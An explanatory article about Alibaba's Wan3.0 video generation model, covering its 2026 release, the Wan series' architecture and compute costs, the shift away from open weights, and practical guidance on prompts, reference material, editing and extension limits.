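# Alibaba's Wan3.0 video generation model: 30-second clips from text, media and documents

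## What Wan3.0 is and how Alibaba released it

Wan3.0 is a video generation model from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. It is a neural network that takes a written description, pictures, video, sound recordings, a webpage or an office document and produces a new clip of up to 30 seconds with sound. Alibaba opened it for public testing on 6 August 2026 and made it generally available on 24 August.

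*Wan3.0 Video Generation*, Alibaba Cloud's guide for developers, lists the model's technical limits. Each request returns one MP4 file lasting 2 to 30 seconds, at 30 frames per second. The user can choose 480p, 720p or 1080p (the number of pixel rows in a widescreen picture), and the default is 1080p. The file includes dialogue, background music and sound effects unless the user turns the sound off. Thirty seconds is twice the limit of the previous version, Wan2.7, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Wan3.0 Generates 30-Second AI Videos From Documents* (2026). A 30-second clip contains 900 frames, and much of the difficulty of making long clips is keeping a face or a jacket looking the same in all of them.

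### Basic terms

The prompt is the written instruction for the video. It can be as short as "a cat running on grass", one of Alibaba's own examples, or close to a shooting script. Another sample prompt in the guide describes a comic scene at a desert petrol station in four timed parts, with camera positions, a colour scheme, costumes and the sound of a toothpick hitting the ground.

A clip is the single video file that one request returns. A shot is a stretch of video without a cut, and one clip can hold several. For clips with more than one shot, Alibaba Cloud suggests 4 to 6 seconds per shot, so a 30-second clip can hold five to seven. A clip can also be one continuous shot. For example, one sample prompt describes an unbroken 30-second shot in which the camera swings back and forth between a film director and an actor. The distinction matters for judging the output because the model has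 to show the same people and room from a new angle after each cut, and any inconsistency in a nose, a sleeve or the position of a chair becomes visible there.

Reference material means images, video or audio that the user supplies so that the clip copies a person, object, movement, style or voice from them. One request can include up to ten images, five videos and five sound recordings. In one of Alibaba's demonstrations, the user supplies pictures of a lip gloss and asks for a 15-second vertical video of a model wearing it. Wan3.0 only draws on reference material, whereas the clip must begin or end on exactly the image that the user designates as its first or last frame. Alibaba does not allow reference material and designated frames in the same request.

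Developers use Wan3.0 through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model on Alibaba's servers. People who use a website or phone app don't see the steps involved, which Alibaba Cloud describes in its Chinese-language API reference, *万相3.0-视频生成API参考* (万相, Wanxiang, is the Chinese name of the Wan series). A program sends the prompt and settings, receives a task number, and then checks whether the clip is ready. Alibaba recommends checking about every 15 seconds and says clips usually take one to five minutes. It deletes the finished file after 24 hours, so the program has to download it before then.

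As eWeek reported, Alibaba has not published Wan3.0's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The older Wan2.2 has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The European Open Source AI Index's *Wan* page links to the download and gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. Users of Wan3.0 instead depend on Alibaba's servers, directly or through another company's product. Alibaba can change the price, the rules of use or the model itself, and no one else will have a copy of the old version.

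### From public beta to general availability

Wan3.0 went from public beta to general availability in 18 days. In a public beta, outsiders can try a product that its maker still considers unfinished. General availability means that the maker offers it as a regular service.

*阿里云发布Wan3.0视频生成模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology), reported that the beta opened on 6 August. The same desk's *阿里云视频生成模型Wan3.0正式上线，单次可生成30秒视频* (2026) covered the full launch, and together the two reports show how access widened. Both list Model Studio first, the Alibaba Cloud service that gives businesses and developers access to the company's AI models.

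| Alibaba's service | 6 August (beta) | 24 August (general availability) |
|---|---|---|
| Model Studio (百炼) | Open | Open |
| Wan website | Open | Open |
| Qwen app | Gradual rollout | Open |
| Qwen's creation tool for PCs | Open | Not on the launch list |
| Wanjing Yike (万镜一刻) | Open | Not on the launch list |
| Qwen AI platform | Not on the beta list | Open |

A service missing from a list may still have had the model, because news reports of this kind shorten the company's announcement. The Qwen AI platform in the last row, for example, appears to be the Chinese counterpart of Qwen Cloud, where Alibaba had offered its models since 31 March 2026, according to Qwen Cloud's *Model releases*. *Geração de vídeo*, a page from Morphic, which resells access to video models, lists Qwen Cloud among the places that carried Wan3.0 from the first day of the beta. Morphic also said that Alibaba was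 extending access on wan.video, the Wan website, to members in stages, so "Open" in the table does not mean free or unrestricted.

Other companies had built Wan3.0 into their own products by 24 August. 凤凰网科技 named the retailer JD.com's Lingjing platform and the photo-app maker Meitu among them. The trade journalist 文少 (2026) added Flova, Libtv and several more in *阿里巴巴推出视频大模型Wan3.0*. eWeek cited a Reuters report that customers had used the model during the beta for advertising, short dramas, tourism promotion and music videos. 文少 wrote that Wan3.0 had already entered large-scale production in the short-drama, film and advertising industries, a strong claim about a model that the public had been able to use for less than three weeks. The article doesn't name a production or give a count of clips to support this claim, and its praise for the model rests on feedback from unnamed business users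 who tested it.

#### What Alibaba said had improved

Alibaba presented the launch version as better than the beta in four respects, according to 凤凰网科技:

- instruction following, meaning how closely the clip matches the prompt
- consistency across shots
- the quality of the audio
- video editing, in which the user supplies an existing video and asks for a change to part of it

TechNode, an English-language outlet that covers Chinese technology, reported the first three. Neither report includes a test score, before-and-after clips, or a version number, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The other details of the launch were the same as on 6 August. 第一财经's *阿里视频生成模型Wan3.0正式上线* (2026), published on the morning of 24 August and citing Alibaba Cloud, again highlighted the 30-second limit and the ability to take in office documents.

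Wan3.0's API names don't distinguish one release from another, so a review from the first half of August may be based on a somewhat weaker model with the same name as the launch version. Developers used the name "wan3.0-video" during the beta, as Morphic noted, and Alibaba Cloud's API reference still listed it on 27 August. The reference's only other name for the model, "wan3.0-video-prime", was also undated, and Alibaba describes that version as equally capable and considerably faster. The names also wouldn't reflect any changes Alibaba made after the launch. For Wan2.7, Alibaba had released dated snapshots in April alongside the plain name, as Qwen Cloud recorded, so developers could specify a particular release, such as "wan2.7-t2v-2026-04-25".

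#### Whether the API was open on launch day

Press reports conflict on the API's availability. On 6 August 凤凰网科技 gave API prices but wrote that Alibaba would open the API fully "soon". On 24 August eWeek wrote that wider API availability was still rolling out, which would mean that general availability covered the websites and apps while many developers were still waiting for API access.

Alibaba's own pages suggest otherwise. Three days after the launch, the API reference had no preview label and mentioned no application or waiting list. A developer needs an ordinary Model Studio key and, according to the guide, money in the account. The reference gives working addresses for servers in Beijing, Singapore, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Virginia, so the service was not confined to China. It also includes a sample reply time-stamped 6 August, the first day of the beta. If that time stamp comes from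 a real job, the API was running for somebody that day.

Those pages show that the API was open to ordinary paying customers by 27 August. The best evidence that it was open at launch on 24 August is a month-long 30% discount on API use, which Alibaba began that day on Model Studio and the Qwen AI platform. It would be odd to discount something customers could not yet buy, so the API was very probably open to them from launch. eWeek's sentence most likely describes the beta, before full access opened.

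### Alibaba's finances at the launch

Alibaba launched Wan3.0 a week after reporting a 75% fall in quarterly profit. The fall was year on year, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's Wan3.0 generates AI videos up to 30 seconds long* (2026), which linked it to heavy investment in AI infrastructure. eWeek reported that capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips, rose 75% to 67.68 billion yuan (about $10.07 billion). It also reported that revenue from cloud computing and AI grew 45% to 44.84 billion yuan in the June quarter. The launch also followed a reported sale of $10 billion in shares.

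The matching percentages are a coincidence. Companies spread capital expenditure over the years in which they use the equipment, rather than subtracting it all from profit in the quarter they spend it. A jump in spending on data centres therefore reduces profit gradually, so the fall in Alibaba's profit must have had other causes besides that quarter's spending.

In the June quarter, Alibaba's capital expenditure was about one and a half times its revenue from cloud and AI. If both growth rates are year-on-year, as such figures usually are, capital expenditure rose by some 29 billion yuan while cloud and AI revenue rose by about 14 billion. Alibaba has committed 380 billion yuan to AI infrastructure over three years, an average of just under 32 billion a quarter. Capital expenditure in the June quarter was more than double that, though part of it may not have been for AI.

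eWeek interpreted the order of events as a message to shareholders: Alibaba raised billions and then at once shipped a product to show what the money buys. The dates fit this only in part. The beta opened on 6 August, well before the company reported its results, and a model of this kind takes far longer to build than the few weeks in question. Alibaba could have timed the formal launch with investors in mind, but the share sale cannot have paid for the model.

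eWeek also called Wan3.0 an important test of whether Alibaba can make its AI profitable. The sums involved make that doubtful for the video model on its own. At the list price, the longest clip at the highest resolution costs 36 yuan. To bring in just 1% of the June quarter's cloud and AI revenue, Alibaba would have to sell more than 12 million such clips in three months. Its results do not show how much it earns from video.

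### The position in December 2026

On 20 November 2026, Alibaba Cloud's guide still listed Wan3.0 as a current product, with no notice of withdrawal or mention of a replacement. The main limits had not changed since August: 30 seconds, 1080p, 30 frames per second, and the maximum numbers of reference images, videos and recordings. An update in the autumn could still have changed the quality of the clips.

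Wan3.0 may have a successor that the guide does not mention. Wan2.7's video models reached Qwen Cloud on 3 April 2026, and the Wan3.0 beta followed four months later. A similar gap after August would put the next version at about the beginning of December, though one interval is weak evidence for a forecast. Anyone about to build a product on Wan3.0 should first check the current list of models in Model Studio.

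## How the Wan series developed and what is known of its workings

Alibaba appears to have published no technical report on Wan3.0. There is no public figure for the model's size in parameters, and no public description of its training data or network design. Researchers normally cite a developer's paper where one exists, as *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) does for the first Wan models. For Wan3.0, *ProxyGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for video models from November, cites Alibaba Cloud's online documentation, and *WorldCast* (2026), from October, cites a GitHub page.

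Public descriptions cover the model's inputs and outputs. Runware's *Wan3.0*, documentation from a company that sells access to AI models, describes a single model that can generate clips from text, first and last frames, or reference material, edit part of an existing video, and make clips longer. "A single model" may only mean a single product, since several networks could share one API name, and a language model rewrites the prompt when that option is switched on.

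eWeek's phrase "in a single pass" for the 30-second clips is similarly ambiguous. It means that a user gets one finished file from one request, but the system might still generate the clip in segments and join them before delivery.

The last main video models that Alibaba described in detail are Wan2.1 and Wan2.2, both from 2025. Alibaba may have replaced any part of these designs since, but they show how the team approached video generation, and we can use them to work out why generating a 30-second clip is hard.

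### The design of Wan2.1

*Wan: Open and Advanced Large-Scale Video Generative Models* (2025), by Alibaba's Wan Team, describes a diffusion model, which makes a video by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The model comes in two versions, with 14 billion and 1.3 billion parameters. The main parts of both are an encoder that compresses video, a language model that processes the prompt, and a transformer that generates the video.

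#### Compressing the video

A 5-second Wan2.1 clip at 1280 × 720 pixels has 81 frames. With three colour values per pixel, the clip contains about 224 million numbers, far too many for the transformer to handle directly. The encoder reduces every block of 8 × 8 pixels to one position and merges each group of four frames into one, storing 16 numbers at each position, which leaves about 4.8 million numbers. After generation, a matching decoder turns them back into pixels.

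The encoder does not compress the first frame in time, so it can treat a still picture as a one-frame video. It is also causal, meaning that later frames don't affect how it encodes earlier ones. It processes four frames at a time and carries over a little information from the frames before. This lets it handle a video of any length without running out of memory, but the transformer still makes long clips difficult.

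#### Attention and the prompt

The transformer groups the compressed positions into 2 × 2 squares and treats each square as one token, its basic unit of data. In each layer, a mechanism called attention compares every token with every other token in all the frames. A token showing a jacket in the last second can therefore use information from the tokens that show the same jacket in the first second.

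A language model called umT5 converts the prompt into up to 512 text tokens, and every layer of the video model uses cross-attention to pass information from these to the video tokens. The Wan Team tried two larger general-purpose language models in place of umT5 and got worse training results. The team suggested this was because umT5 processes each word using the words on both sides of it, whereas most chat models use only the words before it.

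The team trained Wan2.1 on long, detailed captions, but people tend to type short prompts, so a language model expanded the user's prompt to match the style of the captions before generating the video. Given a prompt about a tiny Potato King on a throne, for example, the language model added a gold crown, bumpy skin, a palace in gold and red, a beam of light from above and a high camera angle. Wan3.0 still offers prompt rewriting as a setting.

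#### Learning to remove noise

The Wan Team trained the transformer by flow matching, a form of diffusion training in which the path from noise to video is a straight line. Take a real clip in compressed form, *x*₁, and an equally large array of random noise, *x*₀. Pick a time *t* between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

*x*ₜ = *t* · *x*₁ + (1 − *t*) · *x*₀

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the clean clip. The direction of travel between them, which the paper calls the velocity, is *x*₁ − *x*₀. The transformer, *u*, receives the mixture, the time and the encoded caption *c*, and has to predict that velocity. Training adjusts its weights, θ, to make the average squared error as small as possible:

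Loss = E ‖ *u*(*x*ₜ, *c*, *t*; θ) − (*x*₁ − *x*₀) ‖²

Here E means the average over many clips, captions, noise samples and times. As an example with a single number, suppose the clean value is 1.0 and the noise is 0.2. At *t* = 0.25 the mixture is 0.4, and the correct velocity is 0.8. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.75 units of time adds 0.6, which gives the clean value of 1.0.

To make a new clip, the model starts from noise alone and repeatedly moves it a short way in the predicted direction, typically in about 50 steps. A single large step would produce a blur, because many different clips are compatible with the same noise and prompt, and a model trained on squared error predicts their average. Each small step narrows the possibilities, so the next prediction averages over fewer of them.

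The team first trained the model on low-resolution images, then on images and 5-second videos together, raising the resolution in stages to 720p. The training data included billions of images and videos from what the paper calls internal copyrighted sources and publicly accessible data. Software filters discarded about half the candidates in the first round for faults such as blur, overexposure and large amounts of text. They also removed images made by other AI models, because the team found that even if these made up less than 10% of the data, they could noticeably harm the result.

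#### Fixed frames and reference faces

Wan2.1 already treated an exact first frame differently from a reference picture. Its transformer received the compressed first frame along with a mask, a grid of ones and zeros marking which frames to keep and which to generate. Keeping the last frame as well fixes both the beginning and end of the clip, and keeping the opening seconds of an existing video lets the model continue it.

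To reproduce a reference face, the team placed extra frames before the video, each showing the face cut out against a black background. These frames are not included in the clip the user sees. The model reconstructed them while generating the rest of the video, so attention could carry the face's features into the new scene. The face can therefore appear from another angle or in different light, but the method does not guarantee an exact match. Wan2.1 scored 0.55 on a face-recognition measure of similarity, while competing products scored 0.57 and 0.52.

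### Wan2.2's two experts

In July 2025 Alibaba divided the transformer's work between two networks. Wan-AI's release page for the text-to-video version, *Wan2.2-T2V-A14B*, calls them experts. The high-noise expert handles the early steps, when the clip is mostly noise, and sets the overall layout. Once the signal-to-noise ratio crosses a set threshold, the low-noise expert takes over and refines the details.

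Each expert has about 14 billion parameters, for a total of about 27 billion, but only one runs at each step, so a step takes about as much computation as it would with a single 14-billion-parameter network. Alibaba Cloud (2025) advertised a saving of up to 50%, which makes sense if the comparison is with a model that uses all 27 billion parameters at every step. Compared with Wan2.1, Wan2.2 has more capacity but needs a similar amount of computation. Large language models also use a "mixture of experts", but they usually choose experts separately for each token, while Wan2.2 switches experts once for the whole clip.

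The team tested the design by comparing Wan2.2 with Wan2.1 alone and with two hybrids that each paired Wan2.1 with one of the new experts. Wan2.2, which uses both new experts, had the lowest error on held-out videos. That supports the design, but Alibaba also trained Wan2.2 on 65.6% more images and 83.2% more videos than Wan2.1, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data.

The two-expert models still made 5-second clips. A smaller 5-billion-parameter model released with them used an encoder that reduces each block of 16 × 16 pixels, rather than 8 × 8, to one position. It could produce a 5-second 720p clip in under nine minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

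### Why a longer clip costs so much more

Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the comparisons. Wan2.1's compression factors make it possible to count them. For a video of 1 + *T* frames with height *H* and width *W*, the Wan Team gives the number of tokens as:

(1 + *T*/4) × *H*/16 × *W*/16

The table applies this formula to a small Wan2.1 clip and to the largest clip Wan3.0 offers. 480p is taken as 832 × 480 pixels. For the larger clip, 900 frames are rounded up to 901 and 1,080 pixel rows to 1,088 so that the divisions give whole numbers.

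| | 5 seconds, 480p, 16 frames per second | 30 seconds, 1080p, 30 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 81 | 901 |
| Frames after compression | 21 | 226 |
| Tokens per compressed frame | 52 × 30 = 1,560 | 120 × 68 = 8,160 |
| Total tokens | 32,760 | 1,844,160 |
| Comparisons in full attention | about 1.07 billion | about 3.4 trillion |

The large clip has 56 times as many tokens and needs nearly 3,200 times as many comparisons. Much of the increase comes from length, since going from 5 to 30 seconds at the same resolution and frame rate means about six times the tokens and 35 times the comparisons.

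The rest of the transformer's work grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, so total computing time rises less steeply than the time spent on attention. The Wan Team reported that at a million tokens attention can take up to 95% of the training time, or 19 times as long as everything else. Adjusting that ratio for the number of tokens in each clip gives a total increase of roughly 1,250 times from the small clip to the large one. Memory also grows in proportion to the number of tokens. For a million tokens, the team put the working memory needed in training at more than 8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of a hundred 80-gigabyte processors.

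A rough estimate of generation time shows that Wan3.0 must be very different from Wan2.1 simply run on a longer, higher-resolution clip. According to the 2025 paper, the 14-billion-parameter model takes about 30 minutes to generate one clip on one high-end graphics processor (GPU), without optimisation. If that clip was 5 seconds long at 720p, the same arithmetic gives about a week for 30 seconds at 1080p. Alibaba says that Wan3.0 usually takes one to five minutes.

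Methods in the paper could close much of that gap. Reusing results from one step to the next made generation 1.62 times as fast, and lower-precision arithmetic gave smaller gains. Distillation, which trains a model to reach a similar result in fewer steps, cut the steps to four and made generation 10 to 20 times as fast. If all these gains multiplied, which is optimistic, between 50 and 100 GPUs working together could finish the large clip in five minutes.

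That would still be expensive. At the list price of 36 yuan (about $5.36), a clip that occupied 100 GPUs for five minutes would earn Alibaba about 64 cents per GPU-hour. Newer chips would raise that figure, but Wan3.0 probably also avoids some of the computation that full attention requires, using a method Alibaba has not disclosed.

Alibaba may be compressing the video more heavily. With the encoder from Wan2.2's 5-billion-parameter model, the large clip would have about 461,000 tokens, a quarter as many, and need a sixteenth of the comparisons. Alibaba could also generate the video at a lower resolution and enlarge it afterwards.

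Another method limits how far back attention reaches. The Wan2.1 paper describes a version called Streamer that keeps a moving window of tokens at different stages of noise removal. When the oldest token is clean, it leaves the window and a new one made of pure noise joins at the other end. The computation needed per second of video stays constant, and the team demonstrated a 15-minute video. But Streamer is built on the assumption that a frame depends only on what happened shortly before it. If a character leaves the scene for longer than the window lasts, the model has no direct record of the character's face when they return.

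### The July 2026 papers on music, dance and live video

In the weeks before Wan3.0's beta, the Wan team published papers on three more specialised systems. None of them describes Wan3.0, but they are the most recent public evidence of the team's methods.

#### Wan-Dancer

Wan-Dancer turns a piece of music and a picture of a person into a dance video. *Wan-Dancer* (2026) reports videos of up to 160 seconds, more than five times Wan3.0's limit, in which the dancer's face and clothing still match the picture. *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes Wan-Dancer's two stages. A global stage produces a sparse series of low-resolution keyframes covering the whole piece of music. A local stage then fills in 5-second segments at 720p and 30 frames per second.

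Generating six separate 5-second segments takes about a sixth of the attention comparisons needed for one continuous 30-second clip. Different machines can also generate the segments at the same time, so a longer video need not take much longer. The keyframes keep the segments consistent by giving them all the same plan to follow. If Wan3.0 worked this way, a user would still receive a single file from a single request. It is unclear whether the method would handle dialogue, several characters and cuts between locations, since a dance video usually has one performer and a steady rhythm to organise it.

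#### WanSong

WanSong produces songs of several minutes. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) classifies it as a single flow model that generates the singing and the accompaniment as separate tracks in one pass, without a planning model to lay out the song first. Like Wan2.1, WanSong uses rectified flow, which follows a straight-line path from noise to data. According to *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals*, it has nearly 25 billion parameters and processes text and sound tokens in one sequence.

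According to the same article, WanSong's encoder takes sound sampled 44,100 times per second and compresses it by a factor of 1,024. Thirty seconds of sound would then need about 1,300 time steps per track, compared with the 1.8 million video tokens counted above. If Wan3.0 handles sound in a similar way, the soundtrack adds almost nothing to the computation. The harder task would be to make lips, footsteps and speech match the picture.

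#### Wan-Streamer

Wan-Streamer is a system for live video conversation with an artificial character. *Wan-Streamer v0.1* (2026) describes a single transformer that places the text, sound and video from both sides on one timeline and generates each new part using only earlier parts. The system can therefore send video in short units during the conversation, whereas Wan2.1 had to finish the whole clip first. The first version was limited to 192p. *Wan-Streamer v0.2* (2026) increased the resolution to 640 × 368 pixels by splitting the work across several GPUs, without adding delay.

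*Video = World + Event Stream* (2026), the paper on version 0.3, separates what persists in a video, such as the room and the people, from what changes, such as speech and movement. The total delay in conversation was about 550 milliseconds. A description of what persists would also be useful for long clips with cuts, but the paper reports tests in conversation, at a fraction of 1080p resolution.

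#### Guesses about Wan3.0

*Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals* appeared on 29 July, eight days before the beta, and tried to predict Wan3.0's design from these systems. Its working estimate of more than 30 billion parameters is a guess, made by adding an unknown amount for video to WanSong's 25 billion. The article also claimed that all three systems share a new kind of network that handles several media together, although it also said that Wan-Dancer was built on the older Wan image-to-video model. It was right about the release date, which it took from an unconfirmed leak, but wrong in expecting that Wan would probably remain fully open.

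### From Wan2.5 to Wan3.0

After Wan2.2, Alibaba added features faster than it explained how they worked. From Wan2.5 on, the clips themselves could include sound, including dialogue. The 2025 paper had described a separate model that generated up to 12 seconds of background noise and music for a finished video. That model could not produce speech, or even laughter, because the team had removed recordings with voices from its training data.

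Wan2.6 added multi-shot clips and let users put a particular person into a video by supplying reference material. *Complementary Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Consistent Long-Form Video Generation* (2026) lists Alibaba's announcement of the model under a title that includes the phrase "Enabling Everyone to Star in Videos".

Wan2.7, released in April 2026, was a suite of four models with a 15-second limit on clips. Its functions included text-to-video, image-to-video and editing by written instruction, according to *VPA-Guard* (2026), a study of attacks on video models through their input images. Developers had to choose a model for each task. Wan3.0 combined these tasks under one name.

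| Version | Main additions | Open weights found by 20 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | First open models, including exact first frames | Yes |
| Wan2.2 | Two experts, more training data | Yes |
| Wan2.5 | Sound | No |
| Wan2.6 | Several shots per clip, people from reference material | No |
| Wan2.7 | Suite of four models, up to 15 seconds | No |
| Wan3.0 | One model for all tasks, up to 30 seconds, documents as input | No |

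### Open weights up to Wan2.2

The table's last column comes from Atlas Cloud (2026), a company that sells access to video models, which recorded the contents of Alibaba's official pages on 20 August. The Wan-AI page on Hugging Face offered 27 models, none with a version number above 2.2. The Wan-Video page on GitHub had six repositories, all under the Apache 2.0 licence, and none was for Wan3.0. Morphic's *Wan 3.0* also says that Wan2.2 is the latest open main model, and *VPA-Guard* lists Wan2.7 as closed.

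Some websites say otherwise, including that of Flowith, an AI tools provider, which describes Wan2.6 and Wan3.0 as open-weight models under Apache 2.0. Its page was online by March 2026, five months before the beta, so the claim about Wan3.0 cannot be based on a release.

*WorldCast* cites a GitHub page called Wan3.0, which belongs to an account named "AlibabaCloud-Official". Alibaba published the earlier models from a different account, and the name alone does not prove who runs this one. A GitHub page also does not necessarily offer downloadable weights. Wan-Video's *Wan Video* page, for instance, includes a project that helps AI agents use Wan but has no video model in it. Readers can check whether a supposed download of Wan3.0 has the weight files themselves, a licence, and a link from Alibaba's own website.

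Alibaba still releases some model weights. In July 2026 it published the weights of Wan-Video's *Wan-Dancer-14B*, and Atlas Cloud observed new versions of an open animation model in August. The move away from open weights affects the main series and departs from what the company said in 2025. The Wan2.1 paper announced that Alibaba was opening "the entire series" to help the field grow and give universities good models. It also proposed opening the latest models to outside developers to improve Wan in specialised areas such as education and medicine.

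Alibaba probably made the change for commercial reasons, though it has not said so. The open models had been downloaded 5.4 million times by July 2025 and were good enough to compete with paid services. In the Wan Team's own tests, people preferred Wan2.1 to a model from the American company Runway in 68% of comparisons, and to three leading Chinese products in 44% to 49%. Any cloud company could offer the open models without paying Alibaba. Because Wan3.0 is closed, resellers have to buy access from Alibaba.

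For many users, the closed Wan3.0 model is the better choice. The larger Wan2.2 model needs at least 80 gigabytes of graphics memory to run on one GPU, according to Wan-AI, and produces five seconds of silent video at 720p. Wan3.0 requires no special hardware and generates up to 30 seconds of video with sound.

Wan3.0's closed weights are a drawback for people who want to change the model or keep their material private. With open weights, a studio can train a small add-on that teaches the model a particular style or movement. Wan-Dancer does this to make the model reproduce the steps of one specific dance. With Wan3.0, users can only supply reference material with each request, and they have to send even unreleased product photos and confidential slide decks to a server they don't control. Researchers also can't examine the network. People who need any of this can use Wan2.2 or a competitor's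 open model.

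## Making a clip of up to 30 seconds

Because Wan3.0 is closed, users can influence a clip only through the prompt, any source material and a few settings. These choices affect one another. For example, source video uses up part of the time available for the clip, and a longer clip needs a prompt that describes more events.

### Choosing the type of request

According to Alibaba Cloud, all tasks share one model name, so the system works out the task from the prompt and from the label the user gives each piece of source material, such as "first_frame" or "reference_image". Some resellers have the user choose the task directly. fal's *How To Use Wan 3* (2026) describes separate API addresses for text, still images and reference material.

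#### Text alone

A request without source material suits an invented scene in which nobody has to recognise the people or the product. However, a second request for "a tall man with a grey beard" will probably produce a different man, because the description fits many faces. To keep the same man, the user can supply a still from the first clip as reference material for the next.

#### First and last frames

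A first frame is useful for animating a finished picture, such as a product photo or a painting. In one of Alibaba's samples, an ink-wash picture of a swordsman in a bamboo forest turns into a 20-second fight. Adding a last frame is useful when the clip has to end on a particular image, such as a poster, or lead into existing footage. Alibaba's table of tasks lists a first frame alone and both frames together, but not a last frame alone.

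The picture already shows the subject, setting and style, so Alibaba advises writing mainly about movement and the camera. But its own swordsman prompt also describes the hat, the robe and the fog. Repeating what is in the picture does no obvious harm as long as the description matches it.

A request fails if it combines a designated first or last frame with reference material. Alibaba Cloud's sample of a failed job has the code "InvalidParameter" and a message that includes "Do not pass reference_xx and first_frame/last_frame at the same time." The term "reference_xx" stands for reference images, videos and audio, and the rule also covers documents and web links. Someone who sets the first frame therefore can't also supply a recording of the character's voice. The sample failure includes a task number, so the error may not appear until a program requests the finished clip.

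Alibaba does not explain the rule, but it may exist because the two kinds of input can conflict. A first frame sets exactly how a character looks, and a reference photo with different hair or lighting would pull the following frames away from it. Wan2.1 also fed the two into the network differently, and Alibaba may never have trained Wan3.0 on both at once.

A user who needs both an exact opening picture and a particular person or product can add the person or product to the picture with an image editor, then submit the result as the first frame. If the opening only has to resemble the picture, the user can supply it as reference material and ask for a clip that starts with it.

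#### Reference material

Users can supply reference material to put a particular person, object, place, movement or voice into a new scene. A request can include up to ten images, five videos and five audio recordings, plus one document or web link. Each video or recording must last at least one second. The videos can total up to 15 seconds, and the recordings can total another 15.

Users refer to these files in the prompt as "Image 1", "Video 1" and "Audio 1", numbering each kind separately. One of Alibaba's samples lists an image, a video and then three more images, so the image right after the video is Image 2, although it is the third file. In that sample's prompt, the person from Video 1 sits on the chair in Image 4 and plays the instrument in Image 3.

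A number identifies a file but not which of its features to copy. A photo of a woman in a red coat could supply her face, the coat or the street behind her. Atlas Cloud's *How to Write Wan 3.0 Prompts* analyses 19 sample prompts from a handbook that circulated during early access. The ones with reference material settle this at the start. They might define the woman in Image 1 as Subject 1, take only the clothes from Image 2 and give her the voice from Audio 1, then call her Subject 1 from there on. (A real person's face or voice also raises the question of consent.)

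According to the reseller EvoLink, Wan2.7 tied each voice recording to a particular reference image or video, but Wan3.0 treats recordings as separate inputs. Developers moving from Wan2.7 therefore have to name each recording's speaker in the prompt.

#### Editing an existing video

To edit a video, the user supplies it as reference material and describes the change. In Alibaba's samples, the model turns a whole scene into clay animation, gives a man a new line of dialogue, and dresses two people in hats and a denim shirt from three reference images. Alibaba says anything the prompt doesn't mention stays the same, but the prompt for the hats still includes an instruction to keep the movements, the other clothing and the rest of the scene unchanged.

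A video has the same label whether the user wants to edit it or imitate it, so the prompt has to make clear which is intended. Alibaba requires a phrase such as "edit video", "remove", "replace" or "change to". Without one, "The woman wears a straw hat" could produce a new scene with a similar woman. "Edit the video: the woman puts on the hat from Image 1" makes clear that the model should keep the original footage.

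An edited clip is normally as long as its source, and input and output together cannot exceed 30 seconds. The longest video a user can edit is therefore 15 seconds, which is also the limit for reference video. To edit a full 30-second clip, the user has to cut it in half, edit each half and rejoin them. An added object, such as a hat, may not look quite the same in both halves.

#### Extending an existing video

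Extension adds footage before a video, after it or at both ends. The prompt needs a word such as "extend" or "continue". Alibaba's terms can mislead English speakers, because a "backward" extension adds what happens after the last frame and a "forward" extension adds what happens before the first. In the samples, a backward extension shows a baker taking his bread to the oven, and a forward extension adds a 15-second introduction to a ballroom scene.

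The design platform Picsart offers a prompt that asks Wan3.0 to continue a clip "forward", meaning into the future, but Alibaba uses "forward" to mean into the past. The prompt "continue Video 1 after its last frame" avoids this ambiguity.

The length setting for an extension includes the original video. To add 2 seconds to a 5-second video, Alibaba Cloud tells the user to set 7 seconds. If the original lasts *L* seconds and the addition *x* seconds, the output lasts *L* + *x*. The 30-second limit on input plus output then gives:

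*L* + (*L* + *x*) ≤ 30

*x* ≤ 30 − 2*L*

| Original | Maximum addition | Length of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 26 seconds | 28 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 12 seconds | 6 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 0 seconds | 15 seconds |

EvoLink's documentation is consistent with this. In its example, 10 seconds of reference video leave at most 20 seconds of output, and if the request extends that video, the original takes up half of the output. Any other reference video in the request also counts as input. For a 5-second original, adding a 3-second reference for camera movement reduces the maximum extension from 20 to 17 seconds.

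The result can last at most 30 − *L* seconds, so extension never produces a clip longer than 29 seconds. Alibaba also limits the videos users submit to 15 seconds, so Picsart would have to shorten a 30-second clip before extending it. Picsart nevertheless tells its users that 30 seconds is not the maximum, because they can extend every clip they make.

Users can still make longer films with an ordinary video editor. They can cut off the last 2 seconds of a clip, extend those by up to 26 seconds and join the new footage to the original. They can also use the last frame as the first frame of a new request, which allows a full 30 seconds. But movement and voices may change abruptly at the join, because a single frame doesn't show how fast people were moving or what they sounded like.

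### Writing a 30-second prompt

Alibaba Cloud's *Video generation prompt guide* recommends starting a multi-shot prompt with an overall description, followed by the number, time range and content of each shot. With Alibaba's suggested 4 to 6 seconds per shot, a prompt for 30 seconds could look like this:

> Overall: a quiet comedy in a village post office, realistic, soft morning light. The clerk is a man of sixty with a white moustache and a green cardigan. The customer is a girl of ten in a yellow raincoat. No background music.
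>
> Shot 1 [0–5 s]: Wide shot, fixed camera. The clerk sorts letters. A doorbell rings and the girl comes in with a large parcel.
>
> Shot 2 [5–10 s]: Medium shot. She puts the parcel on the scales. It barks once.
>
> Shot 3 [10–15 s]: Close-up of the clerk, his rubber stamp in mid-air. He asks quietly, "Is it fragile?"
>
> Shot 4 [15–20 s]: Close-up of the girl. She thinks, then says, "Only at night."
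>
> Shot 5 [20–25 s]: Close-up of the parcel. The clerk's hand draws an arrow on it. A wet nose pushes out through a hole in the cardboard.
>
> Shot 6 [25–30 s]: Wide shot, as in Shot 1. The clerk stamps the parcel. It barks again, and neither of them moves.

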